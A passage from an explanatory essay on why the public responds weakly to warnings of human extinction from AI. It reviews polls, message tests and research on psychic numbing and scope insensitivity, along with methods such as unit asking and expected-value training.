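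Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by those about children. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, and those about existential risk came last. In the detailed results, existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme in most demographic groups and fourth out of six among people aged 18 to 24, although the paper's summary describes it as the lowest-scoring theme in every group.

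The forced choice also means that the test measured how persuasive people found each message compared with the others, not how strongly they felt about extinction. If someone found all 18 messages moving but those about extinction slightly less so, extinction would still come last. The scores don't show whether a message about extinction would be more effective than no message, and nobody had to sign or send anything.

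Three messages are also a small sample of what a campaign could say on a theme. One message, about an AI therapist that made someone "doubt what's even real anymore", did so badly that it lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. Without it, the average was zero, meaning that people picked the other two messages as most and least compelling about equally often. Different wording might also have changed the score for existential risk, but that theme did poorly in most groups, so wording was probably not the only problem.

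The paper is a preprint by researchers at the Seismic Foundation, the campaign agency Blue State and the think tank Centre for Future Generations. They take the danger of extinction seriously, so they had no obvious reason to want messages about it to fail. But they also use the paper to argue for campaigning on other themes. They attribute the result to people avoiding thoughts about death, having a poor grasp of exponential growth and lacking any personal connection to the danger. An independent test with more messages would be valuable, especially because this one took place nine months before the attack on Hugging Face.

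Trippenbach and colleagues also looked at online searches. Searches for "AI extinction" stayed extremely low despite several widely publicised warnings. Searches for "AI regulation" were close to zero until late August 2025, when they rose after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots. Searching takes little effort, so this is some evidence that people paid less attention to extinction than to the deaths. However, people worried about extinction may have used other search terms.

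### What people want and what they do

Many Americans want AI development to slow down, but the share who want to stop it varies with the wording of the question. In the Politico poll, 48 percent favoured a pause to reduce the risks and 31 percent wanted development to continue. When Quinnipiac offered four options, 47 percent chose to slow down and 30 percent chose to stop developing powerful systems until their safety can be evaluated. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that very few people in a mid-September poll wanted to stop AI completely, partly because most thought the country needed AI to compete.

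Supporting a pause is a stronger response than expressing worry, because a pause would mean giving up some benefits. In the Quinnipiac poll, 86 percent supported independent safety standards even if they slowed development. But these answers concern what governments and companies should do, and people may want a slowdown for reasons other than extinction.

In September 2026, the left-wing senator Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump, headlined a "Pro-Human Assembly" in Washington, according to Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. Sanders also proposed a ban on developing artificial superintelligence. Public protest is harder to measure. When New York City Council held a hearing on AI safety on 5 October, a "small group" with signs gathered outside City Hall, according to a photo caption in Ortutay and Sanders's *Most Americans think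 artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

Voters responded more strongly to data centres, which, unlike extinction, give people something local to oppose. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for over half of voters in the midterms, though not the most important one. Candidates such as Sherrod Brown in Ohio made them central to their campaigns. Earlier CBS polling linked opposition mainly to concerns about the environment and local resources. Voters who thought AI would do more harm than good were also more likely to object, so some may have been expressing a wider fear of the technology.

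Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota, told the Associated Press that his main worry about AI was losing his job. He also mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which machines try to wipe out humanity, and said of AI, "I really don't have anything I can do to control it." His comments illustrate how a person can take the danger seriously and still do nothing about it, though one interview can't show how common this attitude is.

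Some people who work on AI have responded much more forcefully. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter about the technology's risks. In September, several current and former employees of Anthropic, a leading AI company, also warned that AI could kill everyone, according to The Blaze. Speaking out can damage an employee's career, so it is better evidence of serious concern than an answer to a pollster. But the signers chose to sign and may not be typical of their colleagues. They also know more about AI than most people and have more influence over the companies that build it, so they have better reason to think speaking out could make a difference.

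## Does numbing explain the response to extinction risk from AI?

Numbing may explain a small part of why people do so little about extinction risk from AI, but the evidence is indirect. The most direct test would be to describe an AI disaster to several groups, varying only the number of deaths, and compare their responses. No such experiment seems to exist. Other explanations fit the polls at least as well, and some don't assume that people misjudge numbers.

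### The argument that people are numb to extinction

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Cognitive biases potentially affecting judgement of global risks*, applies the idea from his essay *Scope Insensitivity*, published a year earlier, to human extinction. He argues that the brain can't produce grief a thousand times as strong as the grief of one funeral, so people don't become ten times as determined to prevent a possible disaster when it grows from 10 million deaths to 100 million.

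His evidence comes from studies of smaller losses. He cites the surveys about birds and drinking water, and a 1996 study by Baron and Greene that found no effect from a tenfold change in the number of lives saved. He also reports that people would pay only 28 percent more to protect 57 wilderness areas than one, although the similar comparison described earlier found nearly a threefold difference.

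To explain such results, Yudkowsky draws on work by Kahneman and others, who proposed that people respond mainly to a mental picture of a typical victim, such as one exhausted bird, and then add a small amount for scale. It is hard to say what the typical victim of an AI catastrophe would look like. Someone who pictures nobody in particular, or a robot from a film, might lack even the response to a single victim.

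Yudkowsky also thinks that, beyond numbing, the idea of extinction puts people into a different mode of thought, a "separate magisterium" that they associate with myths, novels and films. People who would be horrified by a plan to destroy Paris can discuss the end of humanity "with perfect calm", and some say the species may not deserve to survive. If he is right, the phrase "human extinction" itself dampens the response, and people might react more strongly to the same event described as the death of everyone they know. He presents this as a personal observation and says that there were no experiments on the psychology of existential risk when he wrote. Later surveys by Coleman and colleagues suggest that few people welcome extinction.

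The legal scholar Jonathan Wiener made numbing part of a broader theory in 2016. In a tragedy of the commons, people ruin a shared resource because each gains by using more of it. Societies can learn from such losses and start to cooperate, but they can't learn that way from catastrophes that are extremely rare or would leave no survivors. *The Tragedy of the Uncommons*, a lecture summary from the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk in Cambridge, names three causes of the neglect of such risks: "the unavailability heuristic, mass numbing, and underdeterrence". Unavailability means people have no example to recall, and underdeterrence means the threat of punishment does little when a catastrophe might leave no court to impose it.

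In his main policy argument, Wiener holds that the best reason to take precautions against rare catastrophes is that people can't learn from experience of them. That would be true even if everyone's feelings grew in proportion to the number of lives at stake, so the argument doesn't depend on numbing.

### What numbing would predict

If numbing explains low concern about extinction from AI, people who accept that AI might kill everyone would still feel little when they think about it. Their feelings and actions would also barely change whether an AI disaster killed thousands, millions or everyone. Low concern alone does not show numbing, because people who think the risk is negligible would have it too.

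Numbing would also have to explain why people rank extinction below smaller problems. A flattening curve can't do this by itself, since more deaths never count for less. But it could in combination with probability. Suppose a person weighs each danger by multiplying its probability by N^a, where N is the number of deaths and a is the exponent in the power function used earlier. Compare a 5 percent chance that AI kills eight billion people with a disaster that is certain to kill one million. The weight of the AI risk relative to the certain disaster is

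0.05 × (8,000,000,000 / 1,000,000)^a = 0.05 × 8,000^a.

| Exponent | Weight of the AI risk (certain disaster = 1) |
|---|---|
| 1 (every death counts equally) | 400 |
| 0.5 | 4.5 |
| 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 |
| 0 (complete scope insensitivity) | 0.05 |

If the exponent is below a third, the certain disaster seems more important, even though the AI risk involves 400 times as many expected deaths. Smith and colleagues' exponents for donations ranged from 0.26 to 0.47 with the eight deadliest disasters excluded. Numbing that strong could therefore change how people rank dangers, if they rank them the way they donate.

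However, people can also be insensitive to probability. *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities* describes an experiment in which the median participant would pay $7 to avoid a 1 percent chance of an electric shock and only $10 to avoid a 99 percent chance. When the threat was losing $20, the median participant would pay 18 times as much to avoid the higher chance as the lower one. If people dread extinction as they dread a shock, a 5 percent chance of it may trouble them almost as much as a certainty, and extinction would again seem worse than the smaller disaster. So numbing leads people to neglect the risk mainly when extinction arouses too little emotion to make them overlook its low probability.

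### Evidence for and against

The closest thing to a test concerns extinction in general. In a study of 1,000 Americans, Coleman and colleagues first asked some participants how likely the death of everyone in a city of one million would have to be before preventing it became society's highest priority. These participants then answered the same question about human extinction. Answering the city question first lowered the median answer for extinction from 20 to 9.5 percent, which suggests that many people had not fully considered how much larger the loss would be.

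But it hardly changed the priority they gave extinction over healthcare, education and three other current issues. On a scale from −3 to 3, where positive numbers favour extinction, the average was 0.54 without the comparison and 0.64 with it (p = 0.25). If people gave extinction a low priority mainly because they had overlooked its size, the comparison should have made more difference. Someone who favours the numbing explanation could reply that the city made people think about the numbers without making them feel more. The experiment didn't measure feeling, so it can't show whether that is right.

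Slovic's own older research seems to suggest the opposite. When he and his colleagues asked people to rate many kinds of hazard, people tended to feel more dread about those that could kill large numbers at once, such as nuclear power. They also wanted stricter regulation of the hazards they dreaded. People may see AI, like these hazards, as both catastrophic and hard to control, which would help to explain why large majorities support safety standards for it.

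Dread and numbing may be compatible, because someone can fear a possible disaster and still feel little for its victims once it has happened. The ratings are evidence against the idea that a danger becomes less frightening because it threatens more people. But they don't show that people dread eight billion deaths more than a million, because they compare different hazards, and those that could kill many people also tend to be unfamiliar and uncontrollable.

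### Doubts about the risk

People who think AI is very unlikely to cause extinction have an obvious reason to do little about it. In earlier American polling by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, the most common estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 1 percent, although the median was about 15 percent.

Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* looked at doubters in more detail. The 2023 statement from the Center for AI Safety (CAIS) said that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Among new survey participants, 31 percent disagreed. Their explanations, which could fit more than one category, included the following.

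| Reason for disagreeing | Share of those who disagreed |
|---|---|
| Other priorities matter more | 36% |
| AI would not cause extinction | 23.4% |
| AI is not a threat yet | 21.6% |
| People will control AI | 8.8% |
| AI has benefits | 8.8% |
| AI is not capable of it | 5.0% |
| The idea comes from science fiction | 2.9% |

Many of these are claims about AI, and whether they are true doesn't depend on how the person feels about mass death. One participant, who couldn't get Siri to take dictation properly, wrote that "it feels like we're not close to this". Yudkowsky himself warns against diagnosing a bias before showing that someone has the facts wrong.

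However, feelings can influence beliefs about risk. Yudkowsky describes research by Finucane and others in which people who learned that a technology had greater benefits also judged it less risky, though the information said nothing about risk. He admits that AI once caused him no anxiety, and that it was the technology from which he expected the largest benefits. Some people may doubt that AI could cause extinction because they have a favourable impression of it, but that would be a different bias from numbing.

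Disbelief can't explain inaction among the many people who accept the risk. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024) reports that in 2023, 47.9 percent of participants agreed that AI "is likely to cause human extinction", and 72.4 percent called AI safety one of the most important issues in the world. People can agree with a statement without much conviction, but these answers would be surprising if most people dismissed the danger. Numbing is supposed to explain the behaviour of people who accept the risk, but Rethink Priorities did not analyse the comments of those who agreed with the CAIS statement.

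### Present problems first

Someone can accept the risk and still think present problems deserve more attention. If this explains the response, people should express worry about extinction when asked about it alone but rank it low against other problems, which is roughly what polls find. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people in three experiments. Participants were much more concerned about immediate risks than existential ones.

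Some critics of extinction warnings argue on principle that people should focus on AI's present risks instead. *Big bang, low bar* quotes a *Nature* editorial that asked people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Hoes and Gilardi found that headlines about catastrophe did not distract people from immediate harms, although the editorial treats the two subjects as competing for attention. The University of Zurich, where they work, describes this finding as a reason to discuss both. Their result doesn't rule out the reverse effect, in which worry about jobs or chatbots could leave people less time to think about extinction.

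The polls fit well with the idea that people put present problems first, but this doesn't fully rule out numbing. People may have this preference because they think present harms are more certain or easier to fix. They may also fail to appreciate how many more lives extinction would take, as in the calculation with the 5 percent risk. Rethink Priorities' participants often said that other threats were more immediate, which supports the first kind of reason, though people may not know how much the number of deaths influenced them.

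### Leaving it to others

In another of Coleman and colleagues' surveys, 67 percent of respondents leaned towards agreeing that society could meaningfully reduce the risk of extinction this century. Respondents were less confident that ordinary citizens could. Someone who feels strongly about extinction might therefore do nothing because they believe their own contribution would be useless, whether that belief is accurate or an instance of pseudoinefficacy.

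Yudkowsky suggests that people also look to one another when deciding how to react. In experiments by Bibb Latané and John Darley, smoke entered a room where participants were waiting. Of those who were alone, 75 percent reported it. When three participants waited together, someone reported it 38 percent of the time. When a participant sat with two people who had agreed to ignore the smoke, the participant reported it 10 percent of the time. Each person may have seen the others looking calm and concluded that there was no emergency.

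The smoke threatened the participants themselves, so their inaction is hard to explain as indifference to distant victims. People worried about AI may likewise see friends and colleagues carrying on as normal and decide that the danger can't be serious. But they have years to find out what others think, while the participants had only a few minutes.

Warnings can also fail when everyone reasons well and no one is numb to the danger. *Cassandra's Curse* (Colo, 2022) models people who each contribute to a shared harm and receive advice they can't verify from an expert who cares only about society's welfare. If there are many contributors, they ignore the advice and act on what they already believed, probably because the expert wants each of them to cut back more than they would choose to, and so has a motive to exaggerate. The model fits carbon emissions better than AI, since only a few companies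 build the most advanced AI systems.

### Nothing like it has happened before

People often judge how likely an event is by how easily they can recall an example, and nobody can recall human extinction. Yudkowsky compares this to how people on flood plains think about floods. Robert Kates found in 1962 that they seemed to prepare only for losses as large as those from the worst recent flood. Later research suggested that dams can make this worse, because they prevent the small floods that would remind people of the danger.

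If this explanation is right, an actual AI disaster should affect people more than any warning. The attack on Hugging Face is a partial test, and belief in the danger to humanity doesn't seem to have risen much after it. People may have taken the attack as an example of what AI can do and as a rough limit on how much harm to expect. But many people may not have heard about it.

A lack of precedent mostly affects whether people believe in a danger and how well they can picture it. It could weaken people's feelings about an unfamiliar disaster that killed a thousand people as much as their feelings about extinction. Numbing differs because it depends on the number of deaths.

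### Three proposed barriers

Trippenbach and colleagues say that three psychological barriers cause the weak response to extinction messages. They take the barriers from general psychology and don't test them separately.

The best-known alternative explanation is that people avoid thoughts about death. According to terror management theory, people who are reminded that they will die defend their self-esteem and their existing view of the world, and so tend to dismiss the message. This implies that extinction arouses too much feeling, whereas numbing implies that it arouses too little. But some of Trippenbach and colleagues' evidence fits the avoidance explanation poorly. Searches for "AI regulation" rose after news stories about suicides linked to chatbots, and messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well in their test. They also acknowledge that people who work on AI safety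 act on warnings of mortal danger.

People also underestimate exponential growth, even when they are well educated and know about the mistake. Rapid self-improvement by AI systems may therefore seem unrealistic to them. This mainly explains why people don't believe in the danger or think it is far away, but it can't easily explain why someone who expects extinction within a few decades does nothing.

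Trippenbach and colleagues also argue that people engage more readily with information they can relate to their own lives. A parent can imagine losing a child to suicide but has no experience of an AI takeover. *The Day After*, a 1983 film about nuclear war, seems to be a counterexample because it influenced public opinion even though no such war had taken place. They reply that people had seen pictures of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and that millions remembered the bombed cities of the Second World War.

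This reply is plausible, and it makes personal connection the most useful of the three barriers. Nuclear war and AI could both kill everyone, so neither numbing nor fear of death explains why people take nuclear weapons more seriously. Familiarity could explain it, but so could a difference in belief, because everyone knows that nuclear weapons can destroy cities.

### Impatience without numbing

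People might also neglect extinction because the prospect of it makes them care less about the future. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Paradox of Doom*, show how this could happen in a model where nobody misjudges numbers. Let m be a person's yearly chance of dying for ordinary reasons and M the yearly chance of human extinction. A selfish person gives a benefit t years from now a weight of

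(1 − m)^t × (1 − M)^t,

because they may not live to enjoy it. It makes no difference to them which risk would kill them.

The two risks have different effects on someone who cares about their descendants. If births replace deaths, the family continues after each member dies, and the weight becomes (1 − M)^t. Only extinction ends the family, so children offer no protection against it. A higher risk of extinction therefore makes people less willing to give things up now for benefits later, and Growiec and Prettner conclude that it also reduces their incentive to invest in prevention.

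The risk of extinction would make most people only slightly more impatient. The median American estimate of that risk, from all causes, is 5 percent within a century, or about 0.05 percent a year. This would lower the weight people give a benefit 50 years away by only about 2.5 percent. Economic models commonly assume that people discount the future by around 5 percent a year for all reasons together, which lowers the same weight by more than 90 percent. Ordinary impatience therefore matters much more. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, an impatient planner would give up less than 35 percent of consumption to avoid extinction in 100 years, though a patient one would give up much more.

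The conclusion about prevention also depends on the kind of risk. If each year of human survival has the same value and the annual extinction risk, M, stays constant, the expected value of the future is 1/M years. Cutting M from 1 percent to 0.9 percent raises this from 100 years to 111. The same size cut, from 10 percent to 9.9 percent, raises it only from 10 years to 10.1, because something else will probably destroy humanity soon anyway. But if AI poses a single danger that humanity could get past, the paradox disappears, because removing a 10 percent risk is worth ten times as much as removing a 1 percent risk.

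The model also predicts that people who expect extinction soon will be the least willing to invest in preventing it. Contrary to this prediction, the AI employees who have spoken publicly about the danger are investing in prevention, but they may be unusually concerned about future generations.

### How to tell the explanations apart

The best explanation of the polls is probably that people put present problems first and doubt their own influence. Together, these tendencies would lead people to say they are worried, rank extinction low and expect governments to act. Disbelief explains much of the indifference among the minority who reject the risk, and a lack of familiar examples may explain why AI seems less threatening than nuclear war. Numbing could still contribute to extinction's low ranking, but the findings about AI can all be explained without it. Avoidance of thoughts about death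 and added impatience have the weakest support.

One experiment could test most of these explanations. Participants would read about a disaster, caused by either AI or nuclear war, with a 1 percent chance of happening in the next 20 years. Depending on the version, it would kill ten thousand people, ten million or everyone. All of these versions would include the participants among the dead, because otherwise only extinction would be sure to threaten them personally. An extra group would read about ten million deaths in a distant country. Half of all participants would also see evidence that donations could help prevent the disaster.

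Everyone would then rate how frightened and sad they felt, say whether they believed the stated probability, and divide real money between preventing the disaster, a health charity and themselves. The explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Expected result |
|---|---|
| Numbing | Feeling and donations hardly rise with the death toll, even among people who believe the probability |
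| Disbelief | Donations are lower for AI than for nuclear war, but not among people who believe the probability |
| Present problems first | The health charity gets most of the money, even from people who feel afraid |
| Doubt about one's influence | People feel afraid but give little unless they see evidence that donations help |
| No precedent or personal connection | Feeling is weaker for AI than for nuclear war at every death toll, even among people who believe the probability |
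| Avoidance of death | People respond less when they would be among the dead than when the victims are far away |

Comparing how much people give to prevent ten million deaths with how much they give to prevent extinction would be especially informative. If people who believed the risk was real felt about the same and gave about as much in both cases, whether the cause was AI or nuclear war, numbing would be a much stronger explanation than it is now.

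## Can deliberate reasoning correct for numbing?

Deliberate reasoning can partly correct the amounts people offer, but there is little evidence that it changes how they feel or how much priority they give to preventing extinction. In most experiments, people offered more to help a large group if they first thought about helping one of its members. When researchers tried to improve people's reasoning about extinction, people changed some of their probability estimates but not their priorities.

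A method can therefore work in one respect and fail in another. It might change the number someone writes down, the priority they give a problem, how they feel about it, or what they do.

### One child first, then twenty

Unit asking is the most thoroughly tested method. *Unit Asking* (Hsee, Zhang and colleagues, 2013) introduced it with the appeal for kindergarten Christmas gifts that Moche and colleagues later reused. Some participants said how much they would give to buy gifts for 20 children from poor families. Others first said how much they would hypothetically give for one child, and then how much they would give for all 20. Only the second answer counted as the donation.

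People asked only about all 20 children offered about $18 on average, and those first asked about one child offered about $49 for all 20, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Bringing In More Donations to the Cause*. A separate group, asked only about one child, offered about $15, so people who saw a single number hardly distinguished between one child and 20. Hsee and colleagues think people ignore the number of children at first, but once they have put a figure on one child, they want their next answer to be consistent with it.

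Two of the original experiments used real money. In one, 320 employees of a Chinese company could donate to 40 schoolchildren in rural Sichuan. In the other, 101 wealthy business students could support the research of 70 doctoral students. A replication also titled *Unit Asking* (Karlsson, Hellström and colleagues, 2020) reports how much larger the average donation was with unit asking in each experiment. The table also includes the replication's own result and two from Moche and colleagues.

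| Experiment | Donations | Average with unit asking, as a multiple of the average without it |
|---|---|---|
| Hsee, kindergarten | Hypothetical | 2.7 |
| Hsee, Chinese company | Real | 1.7 |
| Hsee, business students | Real | 4.4 |
| Karlsson, children, koalas and forest fires | Hypothetical | 1.8 |
| Moche, kindergarten | Hypothetical | 1.9 |
| Moche, childhood cancer | Hypothetical | 1.9 |

The effect has replicated better than the identifiable-victim effect, though it is usually smaller than in the first experiment. Simmons (2013), in *A New Way To Increase Charitable Donations*, repeated the kindergarten experiment twice. The difference was 0.24 standard deviations with his own materials (p = 0.089) and 0.48 with the original materials (p < 0.001), compared with 0.88 in the original experiment.

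Karlsson and colleagues' figure of 1.8 may be too high. They give average offers of $15.03 and $8.25, but their results on a logarithmic scale imply that the second average is at least about $9. The typical increase in those results is between 40 and 50 percent.

The method failed for many people in their experiment. Among those who answered both questions, 34 percent offered an amount for one child and then exactly the same amount for 20. The figure was 40 percent for koalas rescued from a fire and 53 percent for places where firefighters were at work.

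### A larger gift or a better sense of size?

Unit asking could raise donations without making people more sensitive to numbers. If it doubled every offer, a charity would collect more money, but an appeal for 200 children would still raise little more than one for 20. Testing for this requires varying the number of children in need, as Moche and colleagues did in the kindergarten study described earlier. The table compares people who answered only the main question with those who first said what they would give to the child or children in the picture, and shows the exponent that each pair of averages implies.

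| | 20 children | 200 children | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | $39 | $75 | 0.28 |
| Unit asking | $63 | $204 | 0.51 |

Unit asking seems to have moved people's exponent roughly a third of the way to strict proportionality. The estimate is uncertain because the $204 average depends heavily on a few very large offers.

Another result from the study suggests that people were partly adjusting from their first answer. Those who began with five pictured children offered an average of $174 for the whole group, while those who began with one offered $93. Someone who valued every child equally would reach the same total from either starting point.

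Maier, Caviola, Schubert and Harris (2023) tested sequential unit asking, in which people answer questions about groups of increasing size before they reach the full group. They did not find consistent evidence that it made people more sensitive to scope. The method also seems to depend on both questions being about the same group. When people judged an aid project for one person and then a separate project for a larger group, the first judgment did not increase their motivation to help the larger group, and sometimes reduced it.

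Unit asking doesn't seem to work by arousing feeling. In two studies, Moche and colleagues asked people to rate their sympathy, distress and other feelings, and found no significant overall difference between those who had answered the unit question and those who had not. In the study about childhood cancer, people who answered only the main question offered $49 if they had rated their feelings first and $35 if they had not (p = 0.046). Asking people about their feelings can therefore raise offers without drawing attention to the number of victims.

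### Comparing groups side by side

Joint evaluation lets people compare options without first asking them to value one victim. Moche and colleagues write that donors who can compare one victim with several typically prefer to help the larger number. They also cite work by Ilana Ritov and Jonathan Baron, who found that people rely less on feeling when they judge options together.

In Kogut and Ritov's experiment, comparing a single child with a group shifted money towards the group but did not make people more generous, which shows a limit of this method.

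For extinction, the effect depends on what people compare it with. A smaller catastrophe draws attention to the number of deaths, while healthcare and education raise questions about urgency, fairness and what governments are for. This may be partly why extinction did so much worse in Coleman and colleagues' ranking of eight issues than when they asked about it alone.

Even comparing outcomes by deaths alone may not change people's judgments. Schubert and colleagues showed participants near-extinction and extinction side by side, and most still didn't find extinction uniquely bad. A reminder of the long-term future, which death tolls leave out, persuaded some of them.

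### Telling people to think harder

General encouragement to think has produced weaker results. The only effect of the lesson that Small and colleagues gave donors was to reduce gifts to Rokia, and that result is hard to rely on since the failed replication. A more recent project found something similar.

Moche, Gordon-Hecker and colleagues (2022), in *Thinking, good and bad*, tested two kinds of deliberation in Israel and Sweden to see whether either would reduce the tendency to give more to one victim than to many. Unguided deliberation was only an instruction to think hard before deciding on a donation, while guided deliberation gave people more direction. In a later summary, Moche and colleagues wrote that deliberation made people more sensitive to scope by lowering what they gave to a single identified victim, and did not raise what they gave to the group.

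A prompt about consequences also failed in *Type and amount of help as predictors for impression of helpers*, which used eight short stories to study how people judge helpers who give different amounts of help. Before judging the helper, some participants answered the question "How much good for the people in need does X by doing this?" This did not reliably make them distinguish more between helpers who did a lot and helpers who did a little. In five of the eight stories, it made them think slightly better of the helper regardless of the amount.

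Some people may need less correction because of how they usually think. James Friedrich and Anthony McGuire reported in 2010 that the identifiable-victim effect appeared among less analytical thinkers but not among more analytical ones. However, the average identifiable-victim effect now looks close to zero, so there may be little for thinking style to explain. Schubert and colleagues found a small link between cognitive reflection and judging extinction uniquely bad. Neither result shows that training people to be more analytical would change their answers, since analytical people may also differ in education or in what they have read.

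Karlsson and colleagues suggest that skill with numbers might also explain why some people respond to unit asking and others don't, but they did not test this.

### A city of a million, then everyone

In January 2023, Coleman and colleagues adapted unit asking to extinction in the experiment described earlier. Asking first about the death of everyone in a city of one million roughly halved the chance of extinction that people required before making its prevention society's highest priority, to a median of 9.5 percent. A simple benchmark shows how far that still is from treating every expected death alike. Suppose someone requires a 10 percent chance for the city, which is an average of 100,000 deaths. The chance of extinction that would give the same average is

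0.10 × 1,000,000 / 8,000,000,000 = 0.0000125, or 0.00125 percent.

Extinction puts 8,000 times as many people at risk, so the required likelihood should be 8,000 times lower. Even someone who required the city's destruction to be certain should require only a 0.0125 percent chance of extinction. The median answer of 9.5 percent is 760 times that.

One defense is that someone might think the loss of a single city could never be society's highest priority, even if it were certain, because diseases kill far more people. Participants could not say so because the answer scale stopped at 100 percent. Anyone who put a lower figure on the city was either giving a death there more weight than a death from disease or not multiplying probability by deaths at all. Few participants would write 0.00125 percent, and many probably chose any figure lower than the one they had just given. That would satisfy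 the wish for consistency that Hsee and colleagues describe without any attempt at proportion.

The required likelihood changed, but there was no corresponding change in the priority people gave extinction relative to healthcare, education, law and order, transportation and homelessness. The first two columns below show these results, and the other two show results from the training experiment described next. Positive numbers in the last row mean that people gave extinction higher priority.

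| | No city question | City question first | No training | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median required likelihood | 20% | 9.5% | 22% | 20% |
| Median estimate of the chance of extinction this century | – | – | 12% | 5% |
| Required likelihood above own estimate | 75.1% | 62.7% | 60.9% | 77.0% |
| Average priority (−3 to 3) | 0.54 | 0.64 | −0.68 | −0.69 |

Coleman and colleagues conclude that people don't set priorities mainly by comparing how likely they think extinction is with how likely it would have to be to become the top priority. Their result supports this less strongly than it seems to, because the city question moved only about 12 percent of participants from thinking extinction too unlikely to thinking it likely enough. If each of those participants had raised their priority rating by a full point, the average would have risen by about 0.12, close to the actual rise of 0.10.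 Chance could easily produce or hide a change of that size in a sample of 1,000.

### Teaching people to multiply

In March 2023, Coleman and colleagues tried a more direct approach with another 568 Americans. Half completed 10 to 15 minutes of training in expected value. They learned to estimate how likely each outcome is and how good or bad it would be, then multiply the two. One example was a volcano that would probably not erupt, but could kill thousands of people if nobody prepared. The harm was large enough to justify the cost of preparing.

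Participants then did three practice problems with feedback, and 85.4 percent got at least two right. The researchers told them to use the same reasoning in the rest of the survey. This training made no significant difference to the required likelihood (p = 0.46) or to priorities (p = 0.95).

The training lowered people's median estimate of the chance of extinction from 12 percent to 5 percent (p < 0.001). As a result, more of the trained participants thought extinction too unlikely to be the highest priority, the opposite of what the researchers had expected. Examples about unlikely disasters may have made small probabilities seem like more natural answers, or people may have estimated more carefully once they knew the figure mattered. Some may also have lowered their estimates to avoid having to put extinction first.

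Coleman and colleagues offer three readings of why the training left priorities alone:

- People may have learned the method but not known how to apply it to extinction.
- They may already have been reasoning in roughly this way, so the training had little to add.
- Their priorities may be relatively fixed, whatever they believe about likelihood and harm.

They consider the last one plausible, but their own figures give a reason to doubt it. Untrained participants in this experiment averaged −0.68, while those in the earlier one who had not answered the city question averaged 0.54. That gap of 1.2 points is about twelve times the effect of the city question. Both groups were Americans from the same survey website, two months apart, and neither had received special instruction. In the earlier experiment, people set their priorities just after reading about a risk that would certainly kill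 everyone if it came about, and the question described the entire population being killed. In the later one, they had first estimated how likely extinction was. If these differences explain the gap, the way a survey presents extinction can change people's priorities considerably, even though training did not.

### Reasons that arithmetic doesn't touch

People might also keep their priorities because of moral views that a lesson in expected value doesn't address. Coleman and colleagues suggest that some people may think relieving present suffering is more important than protecting humanity's future, but say they did not examine such preferences rigorously. Someone could also believe that a government owes its citizens schools and hospitals before it spends money on unlikely disasters. This person might understand expected value and still think it doesn't determine what a government owes its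 citizens.

Others may doubt that more money would help. A person who thinks a trillion dollars would reduce the risk from 5 percent to 4.9999 percent could reasonably prefer to spend the money on healthcare. Coleman and colleagues note that people may think society can reduce the risk in principle but doubt that anyone can identify which measures would work. Some may believe that extinction is inevitable and that prevention only delays it.

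The other decision rules that Coleman and colleagues mention don't obviously explain why preventing extinction would be a low priority. One gives extra weight to the worst outcomes. Another, the lexical precautionary principle, puts avoiding a catastrophe ahead of any ordinary benefit, however large. Both rules would usually raise the priority of preventing extinction for people who think it would be among the worst possible outcomes.

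### Which responses the methods change

Researchers have measured different responses for different methods, so success with one is easily mistaken for success with another.

| Method | Stated number | Priority | Feeling | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unit asking | Offers usually rise | Mixed results for aid projects | No overall change | Real donations rose in two fund-raisers |
| Joint evaluation | Offers tend to favour the larger group | Varies with what people compare | Seems to matter less to the decision | Real gifts shifted towards the group, but the total was no higher |
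| City question | Required likelihood halves | No significant change | Not measured | Not measured |
| Expected-value training | Estimated likelihood falls | No change | Not measured | Not measured |

A changed number matters most when the number is itself the decision, as on a donation form, where a charity can raise more money even if donors feel exactly as they did before. Stating a lower required likelihood has no such direct effect, because nobody pays or gives up anything by doing so. Apparently no experiment has tested whether any of these methods makes people give or do more to prevent extinction.

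### Rules that take the place of feeling

Governments partly avoid the problem by relying on cost-benefit analysis rather than officials' feelings about each death toll. Regulators estimate how many lives a rule would prolong, multiply that number by a fixed value per life, and compare the total with the costs. At $10 million per life, a rule that saves 100 people is worth $1 billion and a rule that saves 10,000 is worth $100 billion. This is the same multiplication that Soares recommends to individuals, and it matches the straight line among Slovic's curves.

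Direct judgments about such choices are far less orderly. In *Information effects on lay tradeoffs between national regulatory costs and benefits* (2022), Johnson and Finkel describe an earlier study in which they asked 733 people to judge regulations on behalf of the whole country. They asked some people what national cost would be justified to prolong 100 lives, and others how many lives would have to be prolonged to justify a cost of $1 billion. A quarter of the first group gave answers that implied a value per life of $100 or less or, less often, $1 billion or more, compared with only 2.5 percent of the second group.

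In a new experiment with 356 people, Johnson and Finkel tried to make large numbers easier to grasp by restating them in smaller, more familiar terms, comparing them with real costs and benefits, and describing the costs as spread widely or concentrated on a few people. The average value participants placed on prolonging one life rose from $4.5 million to $13.8 million. A few lines of explanation can triple this value, whereas a fixed figure at least ensures that regulators value lives consistently from one rule to the next.

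Using one fixed value for each life saved makes policy consistent, but the value itself may be wrong. Economists often derive it from the extra pay that workers receive for dangerous jobs, or from surveys about small personal risks. Those surveys can suffer from scope insensitivity, and any resulting error in the value affects every decision that uses it.

The figure is also meant only for cases in which nobody's added risk is large compared with their existing risk of dying at that age, as Johnson and Finkel point out. At $10 million per life, lowering everyone's risk of death by one in a million is worth $10 a person, or $80 billion for the world. Applied to the certain death of all eight billion people, the same figure gives $80 quadrillion, hundreds of times what the world earns in a year. Nobody could pay that, so it can't describe what people would give up to prevent extinction. The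 rule may still be useful for small reductions in the risk of extinction, though it counts only people alive today and American regulators' figure is high for poorer countries.

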